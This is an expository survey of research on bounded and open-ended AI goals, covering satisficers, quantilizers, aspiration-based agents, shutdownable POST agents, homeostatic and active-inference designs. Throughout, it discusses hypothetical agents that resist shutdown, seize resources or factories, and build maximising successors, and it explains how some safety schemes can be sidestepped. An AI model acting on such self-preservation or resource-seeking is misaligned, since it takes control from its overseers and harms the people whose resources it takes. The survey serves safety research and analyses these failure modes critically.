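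Evolution shows that a means can become an end, and training can have the same effect. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and picked up the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a capable system would make this mistake, since any current language model can explain why it is one. But an agent could give the right explanation and still collect keys. The example supports Land's claim that means can turn into ends, though the agent didn't reason its way to the new goal, and keys are useful for very little.

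Reasoning can occasionally have this effect too. Bostrom says that an agent generally has reason to protect its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would do less for them. But it may do best to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal if others can inspect its goals and won't deal with it otherwise. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If so, an agent could switch from making paperclips to pursuing intelligence without being irrational. It could equally well switch to collecting stamps, so the argument removes an obstacle to Land's conclusion but gives the agent no reason to choose intelligence.

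Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, an essay that draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of the will to power, reaches a conclusion like Land's without relying on competition. Any system that pursues a goal needs means such as resourcefulness, creativity and better thinking. Because these are conditions for willing anything, the essay concludes that every intelligent system has them built in as fundamental drives, and that acquiring means is the true end of intelligence. It criticizes Bostrom and the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who holds that a true intelligence can keep reshaping its own goals. In a thesis also titled *Artificial Will*, Le (2024) adds that both thinkers model artificial minds on human capacities, values and ends.

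This argument is right that a system that never took any means to its supposed end could hardly count as wanting that end. But it doesn't follow that the system wants the means for their own sake, or wants ever more of them. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It needs to know the way to the shop, but stopping to enhance its mind or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

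*Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares instrumental goals to refuelling. Almost all drivers have to stop for fuel wherever they are going, but the petrol station is not their destination. Bostrom makes a similar point about tax returns. Filling them in helps people avoid trouble whatever they want from life, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

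One way to test whether an agent wants something only as a means is to see whether it would give that thing up to get more of its end. Suppose an agent wants as many digits of pi as possible to be calculated, no matter who calculates them. It can keep its computers and produce a trillion digits, or give them to a rival that will certainly produce two trillion. The agent will hand them over if it wants control only as a means, but it may refuse if it also wants control for its own sake.

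### A mind that outgrows its goals

Bostrom and most of his critics picture a mind that becomes more capable while its final goals stay the same. Goertzel rejects that picture, building on the work of David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver). The open-ended intelligence they describe aims both to maintain itself and to outgrow what it is, and it becomes something its earlier self could not have understood. Goertzel thinks its other goals often serve one of these two aims.

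On this view, an ordinary reinforcement learner is closed-ended because its designers fix the reward and have it average the good and bad prospects of each action into one number. Goertzel would let the system revise its reward function as it revises any other idea. This is attractive because people also question their goals, and it would be less surprising for a growing mind with this ability to drop a silly goal.

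Goertzel calls the combined goal self-contradictory because a radical transformation needs a strong individual to power it but tends to break that individual up. He proposes handling this with paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false. It isn't clear that the goal needs this logic. In his own account, a system can alternate between consolidation and change, and ordinary logic can describe an agent that does different things at different times.

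An agent that can't understand its possible successors can't choose among them by comparing what they will be like. Goertzel asks that the later self be broader than the present one and encompass it. This rules out some changes, such as brain damage, but gives the agent little basis for choosing among the rest. People who have to live alongside such a mind would want to predict its goals, but Goertzel accepts that this will generally be infeasible beyond its next transformation, even if one can often say in hindsight what goals it was pursuing.

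Goertzel adds a second goal, which is to enable every other system to maintain and outgrow itself as well. An agent with that goal might be good to live alongside. But the second goal doesn't follow from the first, since an agent could maintain and outgrow itself in ways that harm others. Goertzel only raises the possibility that the universe tends towards agents that pursue both goals.

### Systems that keep inventing

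Machine learning researchers who call for open-ended AI usually mean a system that keeps inventing, regardless of what it wants. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder and harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at some earlier point. They are learnable if an observer who has seen more of them predicts the next ones better.

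A good mathematics journal would qualify as open-ended. Someone who stopped reading at volume 10 would find volume 30 more baffling than volume 11, while someone who had read through volume 29 would be better prepared for it. Television static would not qualify, because it doesn't become more surprising over time and studying it for longer doesn't make it easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must be open-ended in this sense, because it has to make discoveries that are new to people and that they can learn from. One could object that a program frozen on the day it surpassed every mathematician would still be superhuman, at least for a while. But a system meant to advance science for decades will probably have to keep producing new things.

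But the definition concerns what a system produces and how an observer responds, so systems that want nothing can satisfy it. Natural selection, which has no goals, has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. Conversely, an agent that wants to know everything might keep its discoveries to itself, so an outside observer would see nothing new. Hughes and colleagues could therefore be right about superhuman AI even if nobody builds an agent with an open-ended goal.

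A system can be dangerous even if it wants nothing. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. People run an open-ended search because they can't predict what it will find, which also makes harmful results hard to rule out. A filter strict enough to exclude every dangerous design would probably exclude many good ones too. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that such systems are hard to predict, control and keep aligned with what people want, because they keep changing after their designers have checked them.

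A system that invents things can also invent agents. Natural selection has no goals, but it produced animals that want food, status and, in some cases, knowledge for its own sake. Similarly, suppose a search lets programs compete for computing time and copies the winners. Programs that hold on to computing time will leave more copies, so the search may fill up with agents that seek control, even though its designers asked only for something new.

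## Goals that stop when a target is met

A bounded goal can be fully met, and after that more effort or resources add nothing. "Make 100 objects" looks like one. Bounded goals seem to avoid the dangers of open-ended ones, because an agent that made 100 objects and then switched itself off would need only the knowledge and control that the job takes. But it is hard to write a bounded goal so that the agent actually stops.

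### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in 1956 for what people do when they lack the time or information to find the best option. They take the first one that meets their minimum criteria, as You On AI Field Guide's *The Satisficing Trap* explains. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000 instead of waiting for the highest.

A designer might try to copy this with a capped utility function that equals 1 if at least 100 objects exist and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected utility then maximises the probability that at least 100 objects exist, so it keeps recounting them, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. A penalty for surplus objects, as in a homeostatic goal, would stop the agent from making more of them but not from recounting.

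Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence that wanted only to paint one particular car red could check the colour and also build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

Simon's satisficer, by contrast, accepts any plan that is good enough. If its threshold is a 99% chance of having made 100 objects, it has no need to recount them once it passes 99%, though it has no reason to avoid recounting. Making the objects at a workbench meets the threshold, and so does writing a second program that makes as many objects as it can, since that program will almost certainly make the first hundred. The agent adopts the first acceptable plan it considers.

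Telling the agent to prefer less effort could make this worse, because handing the job to a harder-working successor may take the least effort. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same companion, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an agent to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a mind that will do all the work. They add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind modifying itself to remove its laziness, if that took little enough effort.

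This argument shows that a satisficer may build a maximiser, not that it will. Inventing a powerful optimiser is a strange way for an agent with a workbench and a box of parts to get 100 objects, but it becomes a more natural plan as the agent becomes more capable and the invention easier.

### Sampling from what a trusted person would do

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing. Besides a utility function, a quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution D over actions, which might describe how likely a person would be to take each one.

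The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, splitting the last one if necessary, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D. With q = 1, it samples from D. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing the highest-ranked action that has nonzero probability under D.

Suppose that the utility is the number of objects made by Friday, and that a person given the job would choose among four plans.

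| Plan | Objects | Person (D) | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 50 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Build a jig first | 80 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Hire a workshop | 90 | 9.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Seize a factory | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A maximiser would seize the factory every time. Both quantilizers nearly always hire the workshop, which makes more objects than the person usually would.

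The limit on harm follows from the way the quantilizer samples. Since it keeps a fraction q of D's probability and scales that fraction up to 1, it can't choose any action a more than 1/q times as often as D does:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm from an action that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under D

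At q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If seizing the factory is the only harmful plan in the table, the second quantilizer reaches this limit.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is for quantilization to work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if you can't tell which apple is rotten. MIRI also reports Taylor's result that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. Quantilization also addresses the satisficer's loophole. If a person would hand the job to a maximiser once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million.

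But a hundred times a small risk may still be too much. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of how to estimate the expected harm under D and how much risk to accept. If a task is so hard that people succeed once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that reliably succeeds needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows up to a million times the expected harm under D.

The limit also grows quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a job separately. Each step can be 100 times as likely as it would be for the person, so a particular sequence of three steps can be a million (100³) times as likely. An agent could then seize a factory through a long series of moves that each look fairly ordinary. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers behave poorly. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps brings the limit back to 100, but the number of possible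 plans soon becomes far too large to rank.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the utility function leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose that half of a person's ways of leaving the house include a detour to turn off the oven, and that turning it off is a benefit of 10 and leaving it on is a harm of 10. The hidden harm then averages zero under D, so at q = 0.01 a limit of a hundred times that average would also be zero. But a quantilizer that ranks plans by speed never makes the detour, so it causes a harm of 10 every time. If hidden benefits can't exceed 10, Carey's version of the theorem guarantees only that the expected harm at q = 0.01 is at most 990. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee.

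Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. These experiments are small and old, and they support imitating people more than they support quantilizing.

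### Aiming at an average

A quantilizer still treats more utility as better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) instead describes an agent with an "aspiration", which is a target for the average result of its behaviour. If the target is 100 objects, a plan that averages 150 fails just as a plan that averages 50 does.

The agent first works out which averages it can achieve. Suppose a workshop has ordered steel that will arrive with probability ½. It can make from 0 to 80 objects without the steel and from 80 to 200 with it. Before the agent knows whether the steel will arrive, it can therefore achieve any average between 40 and 140, and the target of 100 is 60% of the way up this range. So the agent aims for 60% of the way up whichever range it ends up with, which is 48 objects without the steel and 152 with it, for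 an average of 100.

If the steel arrives and the only convenient batches are 140 and 160, the agent chooses the larger with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 160 = 152. If the steel doesn't arrive, it randomizes between smaller batches to average 48.

This agent has no reason to recount forever. Once its plan produces the right number of objects on average, a further check that raised that average would make the plan miss its target. The agent also doesn't do everything it can to make up for bad luck, since its target falls to 48 when the steel fails to arrive. Building a machine that makes as many objects as possible would overshoot the target.

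But in this example the agent never makes 100 objects. The average alone doesn't rule out extreme behaviour, because an agent could also average 100 by making none half the time and 200 the other half, or by seizing a factory with some carefully chosen probability.

Dima and colleagues partly address this by allowing targets for several quantities at once. Their example is a shopper who should buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost form a region, and the agent must keep its average result inside it.

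To do this, the agent starts with a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. With two quantities, the average results of three policies form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing actions. As the situation changes, the agent moves its target region along with the triangle and shrinks the region if it no longer fits. Dima and colleagues prove that this method always fulfils the aspiration if the region overlaps the triangle at the start, and that suitable reference policies exist whenever the aspiration is achievable. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

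The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite world, always knows what situation it is in and never returns to an earlier one. It does not cover how the agent reaches its target. Usually many policies reach the target, while few maximise a given quantity. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to choose more conservative actions, and they discuss several rules of thumb for doing so. A plan that includes seizing the factory can still meet the target, so most of the protection against such a plan would have to come from those rules.

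### No preference about running time

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, restricts which futures an agent compares, not how much it wants. He proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to its shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips in two steps to making four in two steps. But it has no preference between any two-step trajectory and any three-step trajectory, however many paperclips it makes in each.

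Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random between the two. This differs from rating them exactly equal, because an agent that did so would prefer whichever one came with an extra paperclip. Similarly, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, although you prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

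An agent deciding whether to resist shutdown usually chooses between probabilities of running for different lengths of time, rather than between certain lengths. In Thornley's example, a paperclip maker can let people shut it down or put one paperclip's worth of effort into resisting.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
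| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. The POST agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so it allows shutdown.

Thornley derives this behaviour from a principle about what an agent will give up to change probabilities. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. You wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. A POST agent has no preference among lives of different lengths, so if it follows the same principle, it will never give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality.

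Comparing options case by case is often a mistake when your choice affects which case occurs. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to a smashed windshield or an intact one, you will wish you had kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer losing $10 to having a smashed windshield, while a POST agent has no such preference for a longer life.

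Agents with gaps in their preferences can also be vulnerable to money pumps, which might give them a reason to fill in the gaps. Thornley answers that they can avoid the pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible.

To train such an agent, Thornley gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, in a setting where it can't remember its earlier choices. He reports that this worked well on some simple reinforcement learning agents.

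The theorem covers only cases where the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. Suppose moving to a remote server would let the agent make one more paperclip in its first step, and would also make the agent harder to shut down. The agent then does better by moving whether its life is short or long, so a neutral agent moves. Although it has no wish to live longer, it is then as hard to shut down as an agent that moved for that reason.

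POST makes the paperclip maker easier to stop, but the agent's goal is still open-ended. For any given length of life, it wants as many paperclips as possible, so it has the usual reasons to acquire resources. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out to have the wrong goals and haven't learned to avoid resisting shutdown.

### One preference that is never satisfied

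Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an agent some bounded goals won't make it stop. People want only enough oxygen, but most would go on improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it, so the two preferences combined are insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a complicated AI to have many preferences and, if even one is never fully satisfied, to want all the universe's remaining resources for that one.

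The arithmetic is simple. Write the agent's utility as

U = S + wI

where S stands for its satiable preferences, I for the insatiable one, and w for the weight it gives to I. Suppose that the output of one power station brings S to its maximum. Any further energy adds nothing to S and a little to wI, so the agent wants that energy however small w is. A preference that looks satiable can play the part of I too, if the agent can never be certain that it has succeeded or wants to defend its success until the end of time.

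They also point out that an AI whose goal can be fully met may still be dangerous. It might need a whole solar system to meet that goal, or see people as possible builders of a rival AI. It would start on Earth in any case, and if it didn't care about people, it might make the planet uninhabitable while collecting what it needed.

One reply is that a small weight limits what the agent will risk, though not what it wants. Suppose S is at its maximum of 1, I is the share of the reachable universe the agent controls, and w is 0.001. Taking over everything would add at most 0.001 to the agent's utility, while a failed attempt might reduce S to 0, so the agent would try only if the chance of failure was below about one in a thousand. But this depends on I being at most 1. If I is instead the number of stars the agent controls, there are easily enough stars to outweigh a factor of 0.001.

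Small weights could also benefit people. If leaving people the Earth means an AI gives up a billionth of what it could otherwise have, a very slight preference for leaving them alone is enough for it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the AI wouldn't give up very much, but it would still give up something, so it would need some such preference. They doubt that people would fare well even if the AI had one.

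An insatiable preference can also be limited in range. A chess program may have an insatiable preference for winning, but it considers only legal moves, so acquiring more energy or territory is not among its options. The preference can be limited in time too. An agent that cares about the colour of a car only until Friday has no use for defences that will last a million years. Such limits seem to answer the argument from addition, which assumes that the insatiable preference is about the world at large. It is less clear how to maintain them in a general agent that can write programs and redesign itself.

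In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument from addition a simplification of a reason that is harder to convey. They believe that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for a planning mind than pushing it a little, by the right amount, without building anything that pushes harder. So they expect that training a capable AI to be easily satisfied would produce only a superficial fix that would not last as the AI reflected on itself and changed. They present this as a lesson of past research. The loophole in satisficing fits their view, but quantilizers and aspiration-based agents show that one can at least define a planner that stops short of maximising. Nobody has shown whether such a planner would survive in an AI that can redesign itself.

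Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks people depends on how much it expects to gain from aggression compared with cooperation. He suggests building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar case for satisfying preferences of this kind that arise by accident.

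Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* develops the idea for agents that get less and less out of each additional resource. An agent of this kind would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. One utility function with this property, for x dollars, is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/50)

The $40 is worth 0.55 and the gamble 0.43, so the agent takes the $40. Since utility never reaches 1, an even chance of owning the whole universe is worth less than 0.5, and the agent would take the $40 over that too. An agent that valued every dollar equally would want half the universe in exchange for giving up that chance.

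Suppose an agent's utility rises with every extra dollar but quickly gets close to a ceiling. The agent is insatiable by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because another dollar always adds something, but the ceiling makes it cheap to make a deal with. It also still maximises expected utility, so its designer doesn't have to invent a new kind of decision-maker. By contrast, Forethought regards how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

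The payment needed to keep the agent from rebelling rises with its chances of winning. If it has a 99% chance of seizing everything, the payment must be about $230. If the agent also thinks there is a 5% chance that people won't pay, no sum is enough, because even an unlimited payment is then worth only 0.95 to it, compared with 0.99 for rebelling. Forethought accepts that the approach fails for AIs powerful enough to be nearly certain of success, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

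## Goals of keeping oneself in balance

In 1948 Ashby built a machine called the homeostat out of four bomb control units from the Royal Air Force. Each unit had a magnet on top that could swing away from its central position, and its swing changed the currents in the other units. If Ashby pushed a magnet aside, the machine usually brought it back to the centre. If the swings grew instead, switches changed the wiring at random until all four magnets settled. The machine then did nothing until someone disturbed it again.

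Keeping magnets centred is a homeostatic goal, and unlike making 100 objects, it is never finished. Similarly, a room heated to 20 degrees today will need heat again tomorrow. An agent with such a goal may never switch itself off, but it might run forever on a small, steady supply of whatever keeps it in balance.

### Reward for meeting a need

Animals keep their temperature, water and blood sugar near certain levels. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward that an agent can learn from. They use the word "drive" for the agent's overall distance from its target levels:

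D = (Σ |target − level|ᵃ)^(1/b)

The sum runs over all the agent's needs, and the constants a and b set how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so an action that increases the drive has a negative reward.

When there is a single need and a = 4 and b = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. An agent that is 10 units short of water has a drive of 100. If it drinks 4 units, the drive falls to 36 and the reward is 64. If it drinks 10, the reward is 100. Drinking 16 leaves it with 6 units too many, so the reward is 64 again, and drinking 25 gives a reward of −125.

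The total reward can't exceed the drive the agent started with. Writing D₀ for the initial drive and Dₙ for the drive after n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for information gain:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

Drive is never negative, so the total is at most D₀, which is 100 in the example. This holds even if the need grows back. Suppose the agent drinks its fill, becomes 10 units short again and drinks again. Its rewards are 100, −100 and 100, which still add up to 100. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves that no behaviour can beat this cap, with or without discounting. (The proof covers even an agent that can reset its own needs at will, although in Metoyer's experiments most agents with that ability failed to learn their task.)

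Discounting has an unusual role here. With a discount factor γ, and a drive that ends at zero, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

When the agent discounts future reward, it gets the most by staying close to its targets, especially in the near future. Without discounting (γ = 1), how far it strays along the way doesn't affect its total reward, so an agent that drinks at once gets the same total as one that nearly dies of thirst first. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent with this kind of reward has to discount the future to stay stable.

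A goal of this kind can easily lose the limit on its total reward. If a designer rewards relief but doesn't penalise the growth of the need, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeatedly making itself thirsty and then drinking. Keramati and Gutkin describe a similar failure in their account of overeating. They add a fixed bonus T for each serving of very tasty food, and their simulated agent settles above its target level. Because hunger keeps returning, the total bonus, T times the number of servings, grows without limit. This one small uncapped term makes the whole goal open-ended, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from addition.

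The cap also limits only gains. An agent in perfect balance cannot improve its state but may still lose a great deal, so it has reason to act before anything goes wrong. Rats can learn to do this. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduce in simulation, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

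### Several needs at once

Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, proposes training AI systems to keep many quantities in balance. Most of their goals would have a target range, with a penalty on either side. Goals without an upper limit, such as gathering resources, would have diminishing returns. He treats resources differently because an agent can store them in advance, while it has to meet a need such as hunger all the time.

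A penalty that grows faster than the deviation leads an agent to keep its needs in balance. Suppose an agent has two needs, each with a penalty equal to the square of the deviation. Being 5 units off on both gives a total penalty of 50, while being 10 units off on one and 0 on the other gives 100, so the agent chooses the even split. If the penalty were simply the deviation, both options would total 10 and the agent would be indifferent. The squared penalty also leads the agent to work on its largest deviation first, because going from 10 units off to 9 reduces the penalty by 19, while going from 1 to 0 reduces it by only 1.

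In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a serious need also makes the others matter less. With a = 4 and b = 2, reducing hunger from 3 units to 2 is worth 5 to an agent that isn't thirsty, but only about 1.9 to one that is 4 units short of water.

Giving an agent several needs to keep in balance discourages extremes, because pushing one quantity very far uses up time and materials that the others require. But it protects only what the agent's targets cover. An agent with targets for output, noise and working hours has no reason to keep a river clean if none of those targets depends on the river. Pihlakas hopes that a general penalty for optimising too hard would prevent some harms that nobody thought to measure. That seems worth trying, though it requires a way to recognise when an agent is optimising too hard.

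A badly chosen target could be worse than none. Suppose someone sets a target of zero burglaries in a large city and the agent can't get the number below 100. With a squared penalty, preventing one more burglary would reduce the penalty by 199 points, while meeting any other need that is 1 unit off would reduce it by only 1. The agent will neglect all its other needs to pursue a target it can't reach. Pihlakas lists such mistakes among the risks of his proposal, along with the possibility that other people manipulate the agent by pushing one of its quantities out of range.

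Diminishing returns don't make a goal bounded either. Suppose the agent values energy by its natural logarithm. A second power station adds 0.69 and the 101st adds only 0.01, but going from one to a million adds 13.8. Once the agent has met all its needs, it would accept a 1% risk of a penalty of 100 for that gain. Pihlakas expects the penalties for unmet needs to outweigh the gains from more resources in many cases. That is plausible while the needs are under threat, but once they are securely met, the agent has no reason to stop acquiring resources unless resources also have a target range.

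Pihlakas has since helped to build benchmarks, including BioBlue, to find out whether AI systems can follow goals like these at all.

### Acting to see what one expects

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have built a broader theory, active inference, around a similar idea. An active inference agent has a model that gives each possible observation a probability p. Its surprise at an observation is −log₂ p, which is about 0.01 bits for something it gave a 99% chance and 6.6 bits for something it gave 1%. The agent tries to keep its surprise low over time. It can change its model to fit what it observes, or it can act so that what it observes fits the model. (In practice it minimises "free energy", a quantity that is never lower than the surprise and is easier to calculate.)

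In this theory, preferences are expectations. A person's model assigns a high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, so a fall to 35°C is surprising, and shivering reduces the surprise. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive, D, is equivalent to surprise, with the probability of each bodily state proportional to e^(−D).

An agent that wants only low surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, but people don't do this, and few animals do. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in the form of a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on what reaches its senses. An agent whose model predicts a varied world will find a dark room surprising and will leave. Friston counts animals that live in caves as agents whose models predict darkness.

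Clark, a philosopher, worries in the same conversation that this reply can accommodate almost any way of life. Sun and Firestone (2020) develop this objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that saying people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave is either false or trivial, because one could explain anything anyone does in the same way. Appealing to hunger doesn't obviously help, since hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who predicts of himself, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

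In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that an agent holds some optimistic predictions so confidently that it acts to make them true instead of revising them. On this view, a starving person keeps predicting a full stomach and therefore looks for food. But Sun and Firestone point out in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, so the theory has reintroduced desires. They add that people often try to prevent what they predict. For example, someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash.

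Sun and Firestone seem right about the theory as an account of human minds. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, also thinks that Friston's principle avoids the problem only as a highly idealised model. The dispute matters less for someone building an agent, because a designer can write the agent's preferred observations into the model. The agent will then pursue whatever the designer wrote, whether that is a room at 20 degrees or an empire that doubles in size every year, so active inference doesn't by itself make a goal bounded.

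Sun and Firestone also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", with a drip for nutrients, a thermostat and devices for every other bodily need. They doubt that people would stay in it, which counts against the theory if it is meant to describe people. But a designer might want a machine that stays in such a room.

Another defence of the theory would get the agent out of that room too. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, point out that an agent that plans ahead has to reduce its uncertainty now in order to avoid surprises later. The score it tries to minimise for each plan is roughly

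expected surprise, judged by its preferences − expected information gain

Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, which gives those outcomes surprises of 0.15 and 3.3 bits. The agent's score is its expected surprise minus the bits it learns, and it picks the action with the lowest score. If it stays in a dark room and goes hungry, it scores 3.3. If it looks for food in the room next door, with an even chance of finding some, its expected surprise is 1.7 bits and it learns 1 bit, so it scores 0.7 and therefore leaves. But an agent that is certain to be fed wherever it goes will also leave if it would learn 1 bit next door, because staying scores 0.15 and looking scores −0.85.

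Getting the agent out of the dark room in this way gives it some of the open-ended curiosity that a bounded goal was supposed to remove. It may also lead the agent to seek influence. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) holds that agents that minimise surprise also try to keep their options open, and Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, describes one version of active inference as empowerment with preferred states added. Strong preferences restrain such an agent. If it gives an outcome a probability of one in a million, that outcome has a surprise of about 20 bits, and the agent won't accept the certainty of that outcome to gain 10 bits of information. Once its preferences are secure, though, it behaves much like an information seeker.

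### Whether a machine's goals are its own

In all these designs, a person chooses the targets. Some writers think the machine therefore has no goals at all. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only a system that makes itself can set its own goals. A living cell builds the enzymes that read its genes, and the genes carry the instructions for those enzymes. Each part depends on others that it helps to produce, and the cell falls apart if this production stops. The cell's first goal is therefore to continue existing, a goal nobody had to give it. An algorithm gets its instructions and its measure of success from outside, so on Jaeger's view it acts only on someone else's behalf.

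Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate a system that produces itself. He doubts that the imitation would be an agent, because engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware, while in a cell the two continually make each other.

Kiefer also blames digital hardware, but for a different reason. A digital computer suppresses the random fluctuations in its circuits, because a program works only if each bit stays as it is. A living body uses its fluctuations to produce movement and choice. He compares a program to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire could burn just as well in any other shape. In his view, a simulated agent has no desires of its own, so it has no reason to do anything except raise the number its designer specified. Kiefer remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, but he thinks that giving a program homeostatic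 targets does not solve the basic problem.

Fluctuations alone don't seem to explain why a system wants anything. A slot machine that runs on electrical noise doesn't want anything. Kiefer could answer that the noise has to run through the whole system, as it does in a body, but a gas is noisy throughout and doesn't want anything either. The explanation must therefore lie in how the system is organised, which is close to Jaeger's argument.

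Jaeger's argument is better, but it is about where goals come from. Natural selection gave people their hunger and much of their curiosity, and people still act on both. Jaeger would say that natural selection produced beings that maintain themselves, which no programmer has done. That difference is real and may matter to whether a machine can care about anything, but it matters much less to how the machine affects other people. If a heating system seizes the local power grid to keep a building at 20 degrees, the neighbours lose their electricity whether or not the goal was the system's own.

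If Jaeger is right and someone builds a self-maintaining machine so that it will have goals of its own, its first goal would be to go on existing. Most of the agents considered so far resist shutdown only as a means to something else. An agent whose goal is to have digits of pi calculated, no matter who calculates them, will let a better calculator replace it, but a machine whose final goal is its own survival won't. Such a machine is also close to the opposite of Thornley's agent, which has no preference about how long it runs. It would need energy, materials and space that people also need.

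Kiefer concedes that machines with real motivation raise worries about self-interest. He thinks these are at least manageable, because one can teach values only to something capable of valuing, and he suggests that agency isn't fundamentally a drive to preserve a narrowly defined self. As Jaeger notes, organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves for their offspring or other relatives, which gives this second claim some support. But evolution favoured those sacrifices because relatives share genes, and a machine would have no such tie to people unless someone built it in.

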